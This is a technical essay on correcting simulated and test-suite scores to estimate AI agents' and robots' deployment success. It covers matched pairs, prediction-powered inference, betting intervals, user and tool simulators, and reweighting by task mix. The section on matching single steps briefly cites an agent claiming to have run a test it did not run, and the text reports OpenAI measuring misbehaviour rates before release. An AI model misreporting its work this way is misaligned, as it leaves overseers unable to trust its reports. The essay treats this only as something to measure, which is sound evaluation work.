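| Experiment | Correlation of Y and F | Variance of Y | Variance of Y − F |
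|---|---|---|---|
| Single-task policy, varied objects | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 |
| General-purpose policy, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 |
| General-purpose policy, three of those positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 |

In the first two rows, the differences vary less than the real scores, which let SureSim save a fifth or more of the robot trials. In the last row, the pairs are half as informative as the real scores alone. The simulator and policy were the same as in the row above, but the researchers left out the starting position that was harder for the robot both in reality and in simulation. The robot's average score on the other three was 0.98, so there was almost no variation to predict. A correlation measured on one set of cases may therefore not hold for another, even in the same simulator.

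The protocol did not match simulated and real runs exactly. Real runs were scored on a five-level scale and simulated runs on a three-level one, so a run in which the object slipped from the gripper scored 0.25 in reality and 0 in simulation. The rectifier corrects for this difference because each environment used the same scale for every case. The researchers also adjusted the simulated lighting to maximize the policy's success rate, which did not necessarily make the lighting realistic. This is harmless if they chose the lighting before the paired runs and kept it the same throughout.

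The test-only objects are a more serious departure. No large collection of real objects with matching 3D models existed, so the researchers used more than 2,100 models from an existing library, after removing those with no counterpart in category or shape among the real objects. Those models came from different sources, so the two sets did not share one mapping. In the experiment with four starting positions, the simulated score averaged 0.820 on copies of the real objects and 0.772 on the library objects. This difference lowers the corrected estimate to nearly 5 points below the average of the real trials. Some of it may be chance, since 120 objects are a small sample of everything a robot might have to pick up. But the theorem does not cover this situation, and more library objects would not help.

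### Replaying one response in a conversation

A conversation is harder to copy than a tabletop, because each user message depends on the model's previous answer. Williams and colleagues avoid this problem by cutting a real conversation off after a randomly chosen user message and having the new model answer only that message.

For a model that is not yet in use, this gives F but no Y. Matched pairs become possible after release, when the model can regenerate responses to its own conversations. The real and regenerated responses in each pair then share the same history and come from the same model. The comparison is fair only if the surrounding software also matches. Williams and colleagues suspect that their environment errors came mainly from generating the replayed responses through a different pipeline from the one serving users, which they say they have since fixed.

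A single-response replay cannot show how the user would have reacted to the new model's response, or how the model would have handled that reaction. The earlier answers in the conversation also come from the old model. Suppose a new coding agent often writes a faulty test early in a session and later relies on it. A replay that starts late in an old session begins with the old agent's sound test, so the failure never occurs. A replay can also produce a failure that would not occur in deployment, if the new agent inherits a mistake it would not have made.

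Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their method is an approximation, and report that simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments. This result is somewhat reassuring for ordinary chat and for the misbehaviour they tracked, most of which a grader can see in a single answer. It is less reassuring for long tasks, where the outcome depends on many steps.

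### Rebuilding files and tool responses

An agent can make hundreds of tool calls to answer one message, including calls to read files, run programs and query services. Copying the conversation into a test does not copy the files and services behind it. Giving an unreleased model access to the live ones is risky because it could leak data or damage a system. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a second language model wrote the tool responses instead.

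Williams and colleagues gave this tool simulator four aids:

- the record of the original session, so that an identical call could get an identical result and a similar call a plausible variant
- the code as it stood at the time, including files not yet under version control, in a container where the simulator could run commands that needed no outside access
- a searchable database of tool calls and responses from other sessions
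- read-only access to network services

The original record also helped reproduce temporary faults, such as a service that failed to respond. Unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour that would not appear in a simulator where everything works. The record is less useful once the new model acts differently from the old one.

To test realism, the researchers showed a language model the shared beginning of a session and two continuations, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. The model mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each aid seemed to help on its own, and the gains added up.

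This result is encouraging but limited. The researchers refined the prompts of both the simulator and the judging model over eight rounds, which tuned the simulator against this particular judge, and another judge might find cues that it missed. The real continuations came from GPT-5.4 and the simulated ones from GPT-5.5, so the test did not isolate the effect of the environment. All the sessions had a complete record of the code, which made them easier to rebuild than many others. A simulated continuation can also look realistic and still end differently from the real one. A more direct check replayed GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 itself and compared how often each kind of misbehaviour occurred. OpenAI reports that the simulated and real rates agreed roughly within their error bars.

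An evaluator who uses such a simulator for matched pairs has to treat the original record the same way in every case. If the company gave the simulator the record of the deployment run for its 60 pairs but had no such records for its test-only cases, F would follow Y more closely in the pairs than elsewhere, which would amount to using two different rules. The company can avoid this by also taking the test-only cases from recorded sessions that it has not scored, or by withholding the record in all cases.

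### Simulated customers

For tasks that take a whole conversation, the test environment also needs a user, and developers usually have a language model simulate one. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 such simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles airline and retail customer service. The people and the simulators received the same instructions and dealt with the same agent.

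The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching up to 77.8%, because the simulated users were easier to help. About 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. In one task, a person returning an air purifier answered the agent's questions in fragments, was unsure which order it was, and needed eight turns, while GPT-4o gave the agent the information it needed in full sentences and finished in three. The agent's success rate was lower than with people when the simulator was one of four models whose developers had trained them specifically to imitate users or human conversation. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following the task instructions, not to greater realism.

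The researchers combined style, task outcomes and ratings of the agent into an index from 0 to 100. The best simulator reached 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The index can hide large differences between its parts, because a simulator can sound unlike a customer and still lead to similar results. GPT-4o scored only 31.5 for similarity of communication style, compared with 87.4 between groups of people. But when the researchers grouped the tasks by difficulty, the agent's success rates with GPT-4o differed from those with people by 9.6 points on average, compared with 8.1 points between two groups of people.

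Asking the model to behave more like a person did not reliably help. On 50 of the tasks, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and push back after errors. Its politeness fell closer to the human level, but the share of its messages expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people. The average error in success rates rose from 18 to 29 points.

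The human data in the comparison also has weaknesses. The participants were paid to play customers and had no real flight or refund at stake. They all lived in the United States and dealt with only one agent. The researchers also used a language model to discard conversations in which participants had played their part badly. In a check on 51 conversations, it rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. If the agent failed more often in the discarded conversations than in the others, the 63.6% is too high.

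The study also shows why test and deployment cases need matching scoring rules. τ-bench checks whether the database ends up in the expected state. Participants judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. If the company used customers' verdicts for Y and a database check for F, the low correlation between them would make its pairs much less useful, even if the test cases copied the starting states perfectly.

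Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, tried to improve the simulated customers by learning from recorded ones. Their system, CUE, turns a recorded conversation into a list of numbers that describes the customer's behaviour and style. It then turns that list into written instructions for the model that plays the customer, and adds example messages from similar conversations. It can also generate new lists that don't describe any recorded customer. They tested CUE on 483 of the human conversations collected by Zhou and colleagues, in which the agent's success rate was 61%. The table gives the distance from that rate in percentage points.

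| Model playing the customer | No added persona | CUE, from the matching recording | CUE, newly generated user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 | 35 | 32 |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 21 | 12 | 12 |

CUE brought the simulated success rate closer to the human one with Gemini, made no real difference with GPT, and moved it further away with Llama. Closer resemblance to users did not guarantee more accurate outcomes, because with Llama CUE also raised a measure of overlap between simulated and human behaviour from 0.01 to 0.63.

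A simulator can also match the human success rate while misrepresenting why the agent fails. With GPT 5.4 Mini and newly generated users, a competing method called RealUserSim came within 5 points of the human success rate, the best result for that model. But the share of failures caused by the customer, as opposed to the agent or the environment, was off by 38 points. Kantharuban and Mueller used a language model to help assign these causes, so the exact figure is uncertain. A developer using that simulator to find the agent's weaknesses would still be misled.

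A single correction should use only one of the two versions of CUE. The version based on a matching recording needs the completed conversation, which may contain information about how it ended. Kantharuban and Mueller tried to remove this information but say they cannot guarantee that they did. If the company used recordings for its pairs and newly generated users for its test-only cases, it would again have two rules. Using newly generated users for both would avoid this, though it might lower the correlation.

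### How much of an episode to match

Two runs that start from identical states soon diverge, because each action changes what the system receives next, and a small difference in a tool's response can lead to a different action. Suppose each tool call has a 2% chance of sending the test run down a different path from the deployment run. After 50 calls, 36% of the pairs would still be on the same path, and after 200 calls fewer than 2% would be. Divergence lowers the correlation between the paired scores, and the rectifier includes any systematic effect on them. The pairs remain valid, since two deployment runs of the same case can also diverge.

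To estimate the success rate on complete tasks, the company should usually match only the starting states. It gives the agent the same code and request in both settings, lets both runs continue to the end and scores the results. If it forced the test run back onto the recorded path whenever the run strayed, the score would not reflect whether the agent recovers from its mistakes or makes them worse.

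Matching single steps suits questions about single responses, such as how often the agent claims to have run a test it did not run. The shared history keeps the test and deployment responses comparable, and one session can supply many steps, although steps from the same session are not independent cases. Single-step results do not give the success rate for a whole task. If each step had a 99% chance of being right and any mistake made the task fail, the agent would complete about 60% of 50-step tasks. An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes would complete more, but replaying isolated steps cannot show how many more.

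Matching whole episodes means also reproducing the later inputs, including user messages and tool outputs. This is reasonable when the system's actions hardly affect those inputs, as with software that only labels objects in recorded video. When the system does affect them, the recording soon contains responses to actions the system did not take in the test. Whole-episode matching can still help the company find where a test run and a deployment run diverged, and so which part of the environment to repair before drawing new pairs.

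## Correcting an average with matched pairs

Suppose the company has frozen its copying rule and drawn 60 customer requests at random. It has scored the agent on each request in deployment and on the matching test copy, with these invented results:

| | Succeeded in deployment | Failed in deployment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded in the test | 33 | 9 | 42 |
| Failed in the test | 3 | 15 | 18 |
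| Total | 36 | 24 | 60 |

The agent succeeded on 60% of these cases in deployment and on 70% in the test. Only the 12 disagreements contribute to the rectifier, which is (3 − 9)/60, or −10 points. The company then copies 2,000 further requests from the same traffic by the same rule and runs the agent on the copies alone, where it succeeds 69% of the time. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) adds the rectifier to that average:

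θ̂ = (1/N) · Σ Fⱼ + (1/n) · Σ (Yᵢ − Fᵢ) = 0.69 − 0.10 = 0.59

As the previous section showed, the estimate is unbiased for any simulator, because E[F] + (E[Y] − E[F]) = E[Y]. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the formula is the "difference estimator" of survey sampling.

Writing Ȳ and F̄ₙ for the averages over the pairs and F̄_N for the average over the test-only cases, the same estimate is

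θ̂ = Ȳ + (F̄_N − F̄ₙ) = 0.60 + (0.69 − 0.70)

This form starts with the deployment average and uses the test results to adjust for which requests happened to be sampled. The 60 sampled requests were one point easier in the test than the 2,000 others, so the estimate drops by one point.

If the company adds the rectifier to its original suite's 82% instead of the 69%, the two E[F] terms no longer cancel. The estimate becomes 0.72, which still includes the 12 points due to task mix. The standard error would be about as small as before, so it would not reveal this bias. If the company has only the old suite's results, it has to reweight them first, as the next section explains.

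The pairs and the test-only cases are independent samples, so their variances add:

Var(θ̂) = Var(Y − F)/n + Var(F)/N

Twelve of the 60 differences are 1 or −1, so their mean square is 0.20, and subtracting the squared mean, 0.10², leaves a variance of 0.19. The variance of F is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The standard error is therefore √(0.19/60 + 0.21/2000) = 0.057, compared with 0.063 for the 60 deployment scores alone. Reaching 0.057 without the tests would take 73 deployment cases.

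### Tuning the correction

PPI adjusts the deployment average by the full difference between the two test averages. That is more than the data support. Of the 42 sampled cases that succeeded in the test, 79% succeeded in deployment, and of the 18 that failed in the test, 17% did. An extra test success in the sample therefore goes with about 0.62 extra deployment successes. *PPI++* (2023) adds a coefficient λ to allow for this:

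θ̂(λ) = Ȳ + λ · (F̄_N − F̄ₙ)

With λ = 0 the estimate ignores the tests, and with λ = 1 it is ordinary PPI. The term in brackets has expected value zero, so the estimate is unbiased for every λ fixed in advance. This makes the test results a control variate, like the substitute scores in active testing. The variance is

Var(θ̂(λ)) = Var(Y)/n − 2λ · Cov(Y, F)/n + λ² · Var(F) · (1/n + 1/N)

which is a parabola in λ. Setting its derivative to zero gives the best coefficient:

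λ* = Cov(Y, F) / [(1 + n/N) · Var(F)]

Substituting λ* back, with ρ for the correlation between Y and F, leaves

Var(θ̂(λ*)) = (Var(Y)/n) · [1 − ρ² · N/(N + n)]

In the example, the covariance is 33/60 − 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.13. The correlation is 0.13/√(0.24 × 0.21), or about 0.58, and λ* is 0.13/(1.03 × 0.21), or about 0.60. The tuned estimate is 0.60 + 0.60 × (0.69 − 0.70) = 0.594, with a standard error of 0.052. This is as precise as a plain average of 89 deployment cases.

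Tuning matters most when the tests are poor predictors. Even with unlimited test cases, untuned PPI beats the plain deployment average only if ρ exceeds half the ratio of F's standard deviation to Y's, which is 0.47 here. The tuned version has no such threshold if the evaluator knows λ*. But tuning does not correct a wrong task mix. With the old suite's 82%, the tuned estimate would be 0.67, which is closer to the truth than 0.72 only because tuning gives the incorrect 82% less weight.

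### Why extra simulation stops helping

The company can run as many test-only cases as it likes, but the gain levels off quickly. These are the standard errors in percentage points for 60 pairs:

| Test-only cases | Untuned | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 8.2 | 5.8 |
| 200 | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| 600 | 5.9 | 5.3 |
| 2,000 | 5.7 | 5.2 |
| 20,000 | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| Unlimited | 5.6 | 5.2 |

With 200 test-only cases or fewer, untuned PPI is worse than ignoring the tests, because it adds the noise of a small test average at full weight. Beyond 2,000, neither untuned nor tuned PPI improves noticeably. Adding test-only cases makes the estimate of E[F] more precise, but only the pairs show how Y differs from F. The variance of tuned PPI cannot fall below (1 − ρ²) · Var(Y)/n, which comes from the part of the deployment outcomes that the test does not predict.

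To get below that limit, the company needs more pairs or a higher correlation. With unlimited test cases, 60 pairs are worth 66 deployment cases at a correlation of 0.3, 90 at 0.58, and 316 at 0.9. Most of the benefit therefore comes at correlations that few test environments for agents or robots are likely to reach.

### Control variates in automated driving

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) did reach such correlations in *Sim2Val*. They rebuilt scenes from recordings of an automated vehicle in a simulator that can generate new camera views, and ran the same driving software there. For each scene, they measured the nearest distance to another vehicle and the average deviation from the centre of the lane, both on the road and in simulation. The correlation between the road and simulation values was above 0.9 for both measures.

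| Scenes | Pairs | Extra simulations | Variance reduction, distance | Variance reduction, lane position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections | 138 | 781 | 82.9% | 81.7% |
| Curved roads | 75 | 423 | 69.5% | 74.3% |

For the distance at intersections, they calculate that an evaluator would need 807 road samples to match the precision of the 138 pairs. More simulations would have helped here, unlike in the invented example. The formula limits the variance reduction to N/(N + n), which is 85% for both kinds of scene, and the intersection results are already close to that limit. With a correlation of 0.995 for distance at intersections, unlimited simulations would have allowed a reduction of 99%.

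The reductions are estimated from the same data, and Luo and colleagues had no larger set of road results to check whether the corrected averages were closer to the truth. The average distance fell from 10.6 to 9.6 at intersections and rose from 10.8 to 11.9 on curves, in each case by about one standard error of the road-only average. Shifts of that size are normal when a correction works, but they do not show that this one did. The high correlation is probably also due in large part to the recordings, since a rebuilt scene starts with the same traffic as the real one. Luo and colleagues also acknowledge that their analysis treats all scenes as random draws from the target distribution, though real collections often contain too many interesting or dangerous ones, and that an average may miss the rare events that matter for safety.

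In their second real-world test, a four-legged robot followed velocity commands in 200 paired trials, with 400 extra simulations. The correlation between real and simulated tracking error was only 0.07, so the control variate lowered the variance by just 0.3%. Luo and colleagues then used 50 of the pairs to train a function that predicts the real error from the simulated error and the command. On the remaining pairs, the correlation rose to 0.62, and the variance was 5.7% lower than with the plain average of all 200 trials. Training on 40 pairs instead gave a 6.0% reduction.

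They state that matching this result without simulation would have taken 38% more real trials, but the variances imply about 6% more. The larger figure seems to come from a separate calculation in which 145 pairs at the improved correlation are equivalent to 200 real trials. That calculation leaves out the 50 pairs used for training, which bring the total to 195.

A learned predictor is more worthwhile when its training data come from elsewhere. In another experiment, Luo and colleagues used driving simulations with non-reactive traffic, which take little compute, to predict the results of more compute-intensive ones with reactive traffic. A predictor trained only on other kinds of scene still raised the correlation for the target scenes, without using any of their matched pairs.

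### The cost of estimating the coefficient

According to its formula, the variance of the tuned estimate is never larger than that of the plain average. On this basis, *PPI++* claimed to give intervals that "always improve on classical intervals using only the labeled data". But the formula treats λ* as known, and the company has to estimate it from the same 60 pairs. Although the method is most attractive when there are few pairs, the improvement is guaranteed only in the limit of many pairs.

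Mani and colleagues worked out the cost exactly for unlimited test-only cases. When Y and F are jointly Gaussian, meaning that they follow a two-dimensional bell curve, the tuned estimate has the variance

(Var(Y)/n) · [1 + 1/(n − 1) − ρ² · (n − 2)/(n − 1)]

The second term in the brackets is the price of estimating λ, and the third is the gain from the correlation. The gain is larger only if

|ρ| > 1/√(n − 2)

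The threshold is 0.13 for 60 pairs, 0.24 for 20 and 0.35 for 10. If the test results are unrelated to deployment, tuning always makes the estimate worse, because λ* is zero and the estimated λ, which is almost never zero, adds noise.

Using the same pairs to choose λ and to compute the estimate causes two further problems when the data are not Gaussian. The estimate is slightly biased, by about 0.4 points in the invented example. The usual standard error is also too small, because it treats λ as fixed even though the evaluator chose it to minimise the variance on the same data. The resulting interval is always narrower than the one from deployment scores alone, even when the estimate is less accurate. In one experiment with 20 labelled cases, such intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time.

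Cross-fitting avoids the bias. The company splits the pairs into two halves, estimates λ on each half, applies each estimate to the other half, and averages the two results. Using only half the pairs makes each estimate of λ noisier, which raises the Gaussian threshold to 1/√(n/2 − 2), or 0.19 for 60 pairs and 0.35 for 20. Mani and colleagues also give an exact variance for cross-fitting that holds for binary scores. For the invented table, this variance gives a standard error of 5.3 points, compared with 5.2 if the company knew the best λ. Tuning is clearly worthwhile with 60 pairs and a correlation of 0.58.

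The Gaussian thresholds can be too low for non-Gaussian data. Mani and colleagues tested the methods on protein data with predictions from the AI system AlphaFold, where the correlation was 0.81. Under the Gaussian rule, tuning should help from 4 labelled cases, or 8 with cross-fitting, but in the experiment it helped only from 10 and 20 respectively. An evaluator with about two dozen pairs should therefore rely on the tuned estimate only if the correlation is well above the threshold.

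### Twenty robot trials

The hybrid protocol in MetaFine, a framework for evaluating precise robot manipulation, uses a sample that small. In *Beyond Binary Success*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scanned a real scene with a phone, rebuilt it in a simulator and had two general-purpose robot policies, π0 and π0.5, perform a grasping task. They collected three sets of 20 paired trials for each policy and used PPI to combine each set with many simulations.

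| | π0.5 | π0 |
|---|---|---|
| Range of the three real-only estimates | 55% to 75% | 55% to 65% |
| Standard deviation of the real-only estimates | 11.5 points | 5.8 points |
| Standard deviation after PPI | 2.6 points | 2.9 points |

One estimate for π0.5 based only on real trials was 55%. Correction raised it to 66%, and a larger set of real trials gave 65%. The driving study had no such comparison.

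But the pairs are too weakly correlated to produce an improvement this large. Over all 60 paired trials with π0.5, the robot succeeded in both settings 29 times, only in reality 12 times, only in simulation 7 times, and in neither 12 times. These counts give a correlation of 0.32, and those for π0 give 0.48. With 20 pairs and a correlation of 0.32, the best possible λ would lower the standard error from 10.4 points to about 9.8, and untuned PPI would raise it to 12.4, so both would leave it far above 2.6.

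Xu and colleagues computed each standard deviation from only three estimates, which can lie close together by luck. If the true standard error were 9.8 points, three estimates would have a standard deviation of 2.6 points or less about 7% of the time. For π0, the corresponding chance is about 9%. The results are therefore weak evidence that PPI makes an estimate from 20 trials several times more precise. More sets of trials would show whether it does.

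### Three kinds of confidence interval

The company also needs a confidence interval around its estimate. The usual one relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent draws approximately follows a bell curve. For the tuned estimate, 59.4% plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval of 49% to 70%. Statisticians call this interval asymptotic because its coverage approaches 95% as the sample grows but isn't guaranteed at any particular sample size. The approximation is worst for small samples and for success rates near 0 or 1.

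By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that an unbiased estimate misses its target by a or more is at most its variance divided by a², whatever the shape of the distribution. Setting this bound to 5% gives a margin of 1/√0.05, or 4.5 standard errors, so the interval runs from 36% to 83%. The margin also grows quickly with the confidence level, reaching 32 standard errors at 99.9%, compared with 3.3 for the bell curve.

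Luo and colleagues offer both intervals with their control variate. Badithela and colleagues object that even the Chebyshev interval has no guarantee here, because Chebyshev's inequality requires the true variance. The evaluator has only an estimate, and if that estimate is too low, the margin will be too small.

SureSim instead uses an interval based on betting, which has guaranteed coverage at every sample size. It requires only independent draws and scores with known upper and lower limits. To test each possible value m of the true mean, we imagine a gambler who bets against it.

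Suppose the company uses only its 60 deployment scores to test whether the agent's success rate could be 80%. The gambler starts with 1 unit and bets that the rate is lower. Each success multiplies the capital by 0.9 and each failure by 1.4. If the rate is 80%, the game is fair, because 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 1.4 = 1. In a fair game, the chance that the capital ever reaches 40 times its starting value is at most 1 in 40. After 36 successes and 24 failures, the capital is 0.9³⁶ × 1.4²⁴, or about 72, which is above 40, so the company rejects 80%.

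For a rate of 75%, the fair factors with the same stake are 0.875 and 1.375, and the capital ends at about 17. A rate of 75% stays in the interval unless the capital passed 40 along the way. A second gambler bets that the rate is higher than m, also with a 1-in-40 chance of a false rejection, which brings the total chance to 5%. The interval contains every value that neither gambler has rejected. In the algorithm that Badithela and colleagues use, the gamblers bet more when the earlier scores have low variance, which makes the interval narrower than one based only on the limits of the scores.

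To apply this to PPI, SureSim turns the estimate into an average of single numbers. Each test-only case counts as F. Each pair counts as

F + [(n + N)/n] · (Y − F)

In the invented example, the multiplier is 2,060/60, or 34.3. A case that succeeded in the test and failed in deployment therefore counts as −33.3, and the average over all 2,060 cases is 0.590. The algorithm has to allow for values between −34.3 and 35.3.

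A two-stage version computes one interval for the rectifier and another for the test average, then adds them. The two intervals have to share the permitted 5% error, which makes the combined interval wider unless there are very many simulations. Badithela and colleagues recommend giving about nine tenths of the permitted error to the rectifier, which has less data.

### How many robot trials SureSim saved

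In the robot experiments from the previous section, Badithela and colleagues repeatedly drew 60 of their 120 objects and computed 90% intervals with and without simulation. To measure how much robot time simulation saved, they added trials to the real-only method until its interval was narrower than SureSim's.

| Experiment | Correlation | Extra simulations | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|
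| Single-task policy | 0.72 | 700 | Over 25% |
| General-purpose policy, four starting positions | 0.59 | 2,100 | Over 20% |
| General-purpose policy, three of those positions | −0.05 | 2,100 | None |

The 0.72 is the average they report with this result. Their summary statistics give 0.70, the figure in the earlier table.

In the first experiment, the average width of the interval fell by about 14%, from 0.187 to 0.16. The variance of Y − F was about half that of Y, so an interval based on the bell curve could have shrunk by up to 28%. Guaranteeing coverage seems to lose a good part of that possible reduction. An evaluator may still prefer the guaranteed interval, particularly when deciding whether a robot is safe to use.

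The savings also levelled off, as the theory predicts. In the second experiment, SureSim gained almost nothing after about 500 simulations. Badithela and colleagues then reused their 2,100 simulated objects to imitate a run of 50,000 simulations. The one-stage interval reached its limit within 5,000 simulations, while the two-stage interval was still approaching it at 50,000.

In the third experiment, where the robot nearly always succeeded, no version of SureSim improved on the real-only interval. Tuning λ would not have helped. At a correlation of −0.05, the best possible λ would lower the variance by 0.25%, but under the Gaussian formula, estimating λ from 60 pairs would raise it by 1.7%.

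Reporting whichever is narrower of the corrected and real-only intervals, as a company with a mediocre test environment may be tempted to do, lowers the coverage, because an interval that happens to be narrow is more likely to miss. Badithela and colleagues include a hedged version that allows for this choice by splitting the permitted error in advance, with three quarters for the corrected interval and one quarter for the real-only one.

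### An estimate without matched pairs

All these methods need pairs. In 2026, Chen, Mahboob and Weng, in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, proposed an estimator that does not, and claimed that it can beat the plain average even with simulators that have nothing to do with the robot. It also uses bets, but for a different purpose. The intervals above use them to reject possible values of the mean, whereas here they determine how much each real trial counts in the average. The evaluator starts with a bank of simulators, each of which predicts a mean and a variance for the score, and proceeds as follows:

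1. Before each real trial, combine the predictions into one mean m and one variance v, giving more weight to simulators that have predicted well so far.
2. Set the bet b to κ · |m − θ̂|/v, up to a maximum of 1, where θ̂ is the current estimate and κ is a fraction that controls caution.
3. Run the trial and record its score y.
4. Update θ̂ to the weighted average Σ bᵢyᵢ / Σ bᵢ.

The bet follows the Kelly criterion, a gambling rule that sets stakes in proportion to the expected advantage divided by the variance. Chen and colleagues state that the weighted average has a lower mean squared error than the plain one if and only if

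σ²/n − Σ wₜ²σₜ² > (Σ wₜδₜ)²

Here σ² is the variance of the score and wₜ is trial t's share of the total weight. σₜ² is the variance of the score given that weight, and δₜ is the difference between the expected score given that weight and the true mean. The left side is meant to be the reduction in variance and the right side the squared bias.

Suppose first that the weights do not depend on the outcomes. Then every σₜ² equals σ² and every δₜ is zero. The weights add up to 1, so the sum of their squares is at least 1/n, with equality only when all the weights are the same. The left side is then at most zero, so the condition cannot hold. For example, if the company gave half of its 60 deployment cases double weight, the standard error would rise from 6.3 to 6.7 points. Chen and colleagues show that their bets approximate weighting by inverse variance, but random draws from one distribution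 all have the same variance, so this weighting gives the plain average.

Any improvement must therefore come from later bets that depend on earlier outcomes. Suppose a system succeeds half the time and the evaluator can run only three trials. The bank holds a single simulator, v is 0.25, κ is 1 and the initial estimate is 0. If the simulator predicts a mean of 50%, the bet is 1 until the running average equals 50%, and 0 from then on. One success and one failure in the first two trials then fix the estimate at the correct value, 50%. Over all possible outcomes, the mean squared error is 0.069, compared with 0.083 for the plain average of three trials. If the simulator instead predicts 100%, a success on the first trial fixes the estimate at 100%, and the mean squared error is 0.167, twice that of the plain average.

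So the estimator can beat the plain average, but the stated condition does not identify when. In the favourable case, the estimate improves even though the left side of the condition is still zero or negative. The gain comes from covariance between trials, which the condition omits. Whenever testing stops after two trials, one was a success and the other a failure, so their errors cancel.

The example also shows that this estimator relies on the simulators' prediction instead of matched pairs. The bets shrink as the running average approaches that prediction, so the estimate tends to settle near it. This helps if the prediction is close to the true mean and does harm if it is not. Unlike PPI, this estimator does not remain unbiased when the simulator is useless.

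The experiments fit this explanation. The best results came from an "ideal" version that sets its bets using the true mean, which no evaluator would know. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this is circular and offer the simulator bank as a practical substitute. They tested it on a robot arm that moves a bucket to a target, using banks of artificial probability distributions in place of robot simulators. Most banks gave a lower average error than the plain average did, especially in later trials. A bank whose distributions were deliberately skewed towards low values did not help.

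Even the favourable robot results rest on little data. The researchers ran 119 trials and evaluated the methods on 90 sequences of 30 consecutive trials. Neighbouring sequences share 29 of their 30 trials, and at most three sequences can be chosen without any overlap. The researchers also used the average of the same 119 trials as the true value, although that average has a margin of error of 13%.

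Chen and colleagues check the bets during a test by tracking the gambler's capital, which grows when the simulators correctly predict whether scores will fall above or below the current estimate. If the simulators provide no advantage, the capital has at most a 5% chance of ending at 20 or more times its starting value. Growth is therefore evidence that the simulators predict the direction of the next score, but Chen and colleagues caution that it does not give the probability that the weighted average beats the plain one.

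## Correcting for a different mix of tasks

Even with no scored deployment cases, the company can remove the part of the gap that comes from the task mix, using only its customers' requests. It replaces the unknown Y(x) in the target with F(x), the success rate on that kind of task in its original suite. The result, Σ p_dep(x) · F(x), is the 70% calculated earlier. Statisticians call this post-stratification, because the evaluator sorts the cases into groups after drawing them. Multiplying and dividing each term by p_test(x) turns the same estimate into a weighted average over the N test cases:

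θ̂ = (1/N) · Σ w(xᵢ) · Fᵢ, where w(x) = p_dep(x)/p_test(x)

The importance weight w is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for a routine task and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for a hard one. The suite's 2,000 cases include 1,440 routine successes and 200 hard successes, so the corrected success rate is (0.625 × 1,440 + 2.5 × 200)/2,000 = 0.70 again. With only a few groups, the two methods give the same estimate. Weights become useful when the features are too numerous or too fine-grained to put in a table.

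Unequal weights cost precision, because the result now depends heavily on the 400 hard cases. A common rule of thumb for the number of equally weighted cases that would be as precise is

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ² = 2,000² / (1,600 × 0.625² + 400 × 2.5²) = 1,280

The standard error is about 1.3 points, compared with 0.9 for the unweighted average.

This assumes that the company knows the customers' mix exactly. Each additional percentage point of hard requests lowers the estimate by 0.4 points. If the company classifies only 60 requests, the share of hard ones has a standard error of 6.5 points, which contributes a standard error of 0.4 × 6.5 = 2.6 points to the estimate. The combined standard error is √(1.3² + 2.6²), or about 2.9 points. Classifying 2,000 requests reduces it to 1.4 points. The company has little reason to stop at 60, since nobody has to score the agent's work on these requests.

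### The shared-response assumption

The true success rate is 60%, so the corrected estimate is still 10 points too high. The 95% interval runs from 67% to 73% when the company classifies 2,000 requests, and from 64% to 76% when it classifies 60. Both intervals exclude the true value because the standard error does not account for this bias.

Replacing Y(x) with F(x) assumes that the agent does equally well in both settings on tasks with the same recorded features (the shared-response assumption). This is false when difficulty is the only recorded feature, because the agent completes 50% of the suite's hard tasks but only 35% of the customers' hard tasks.

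Success rates for each type of task may match between the test suite and deployment if the evaluator records more about each task. Suppose the agent completes 60% of hard tasks when the request is detailed and 30% when it is sparse, in both settings. If two thirds of the suite's hard requests are detailed but only one sixth of the customers' are, the agent completes 50% of hard tasks in the suite and 35% in deployment. Weighting by both difficulty and detail would then give the correct 35% for customers' hard tasks. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) studies this problem for models that read text. It assumes that responses would agree if the evaluator could account for every relevant variable, then examines the bias that arises when some of those variables are missing from the text.

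Adding features reduces precision, however. A sparse hard request would have a weight of 6.25, and the suite's 2,000 cases would be only as precise as about 670 equally weighted ones. Features of the request also can't correct for differences that come from the test environment itself, such as a sandbox where every tool works.

The assumption is easier to defend between two test suites that run and score the agent the same way. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) predicts a language model's score on a new set of coding prompts by reweighting its results on an existing benchmark, without running any code for the new prompts. It assumes that, for a fixed model and metric, the distribution of prompts entirely determines the expected score. That is reasonable when only the prompts change, but between a test suite and real use, the tools, the surrounding software and often the scoring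 rule change too.

### Weights from a classifier

Real requests do not come labelled "routine" or "hard", and an evaluator may want to compare their full text. Estimating the density of every possible text in each setting is hopeless, but the weight needs only the ratio of the two densities, and a classifier can learn that ratio. The evaluator pools the test cases with the deployment requests and trains a classifier to tell which setting each came from. If s(x) is the classifier's probability that a case comes from deployment, Bayes' rule gives

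w(x) = [s(x) / (1 − s(x))] · (number of test cases / number of deployment requests)

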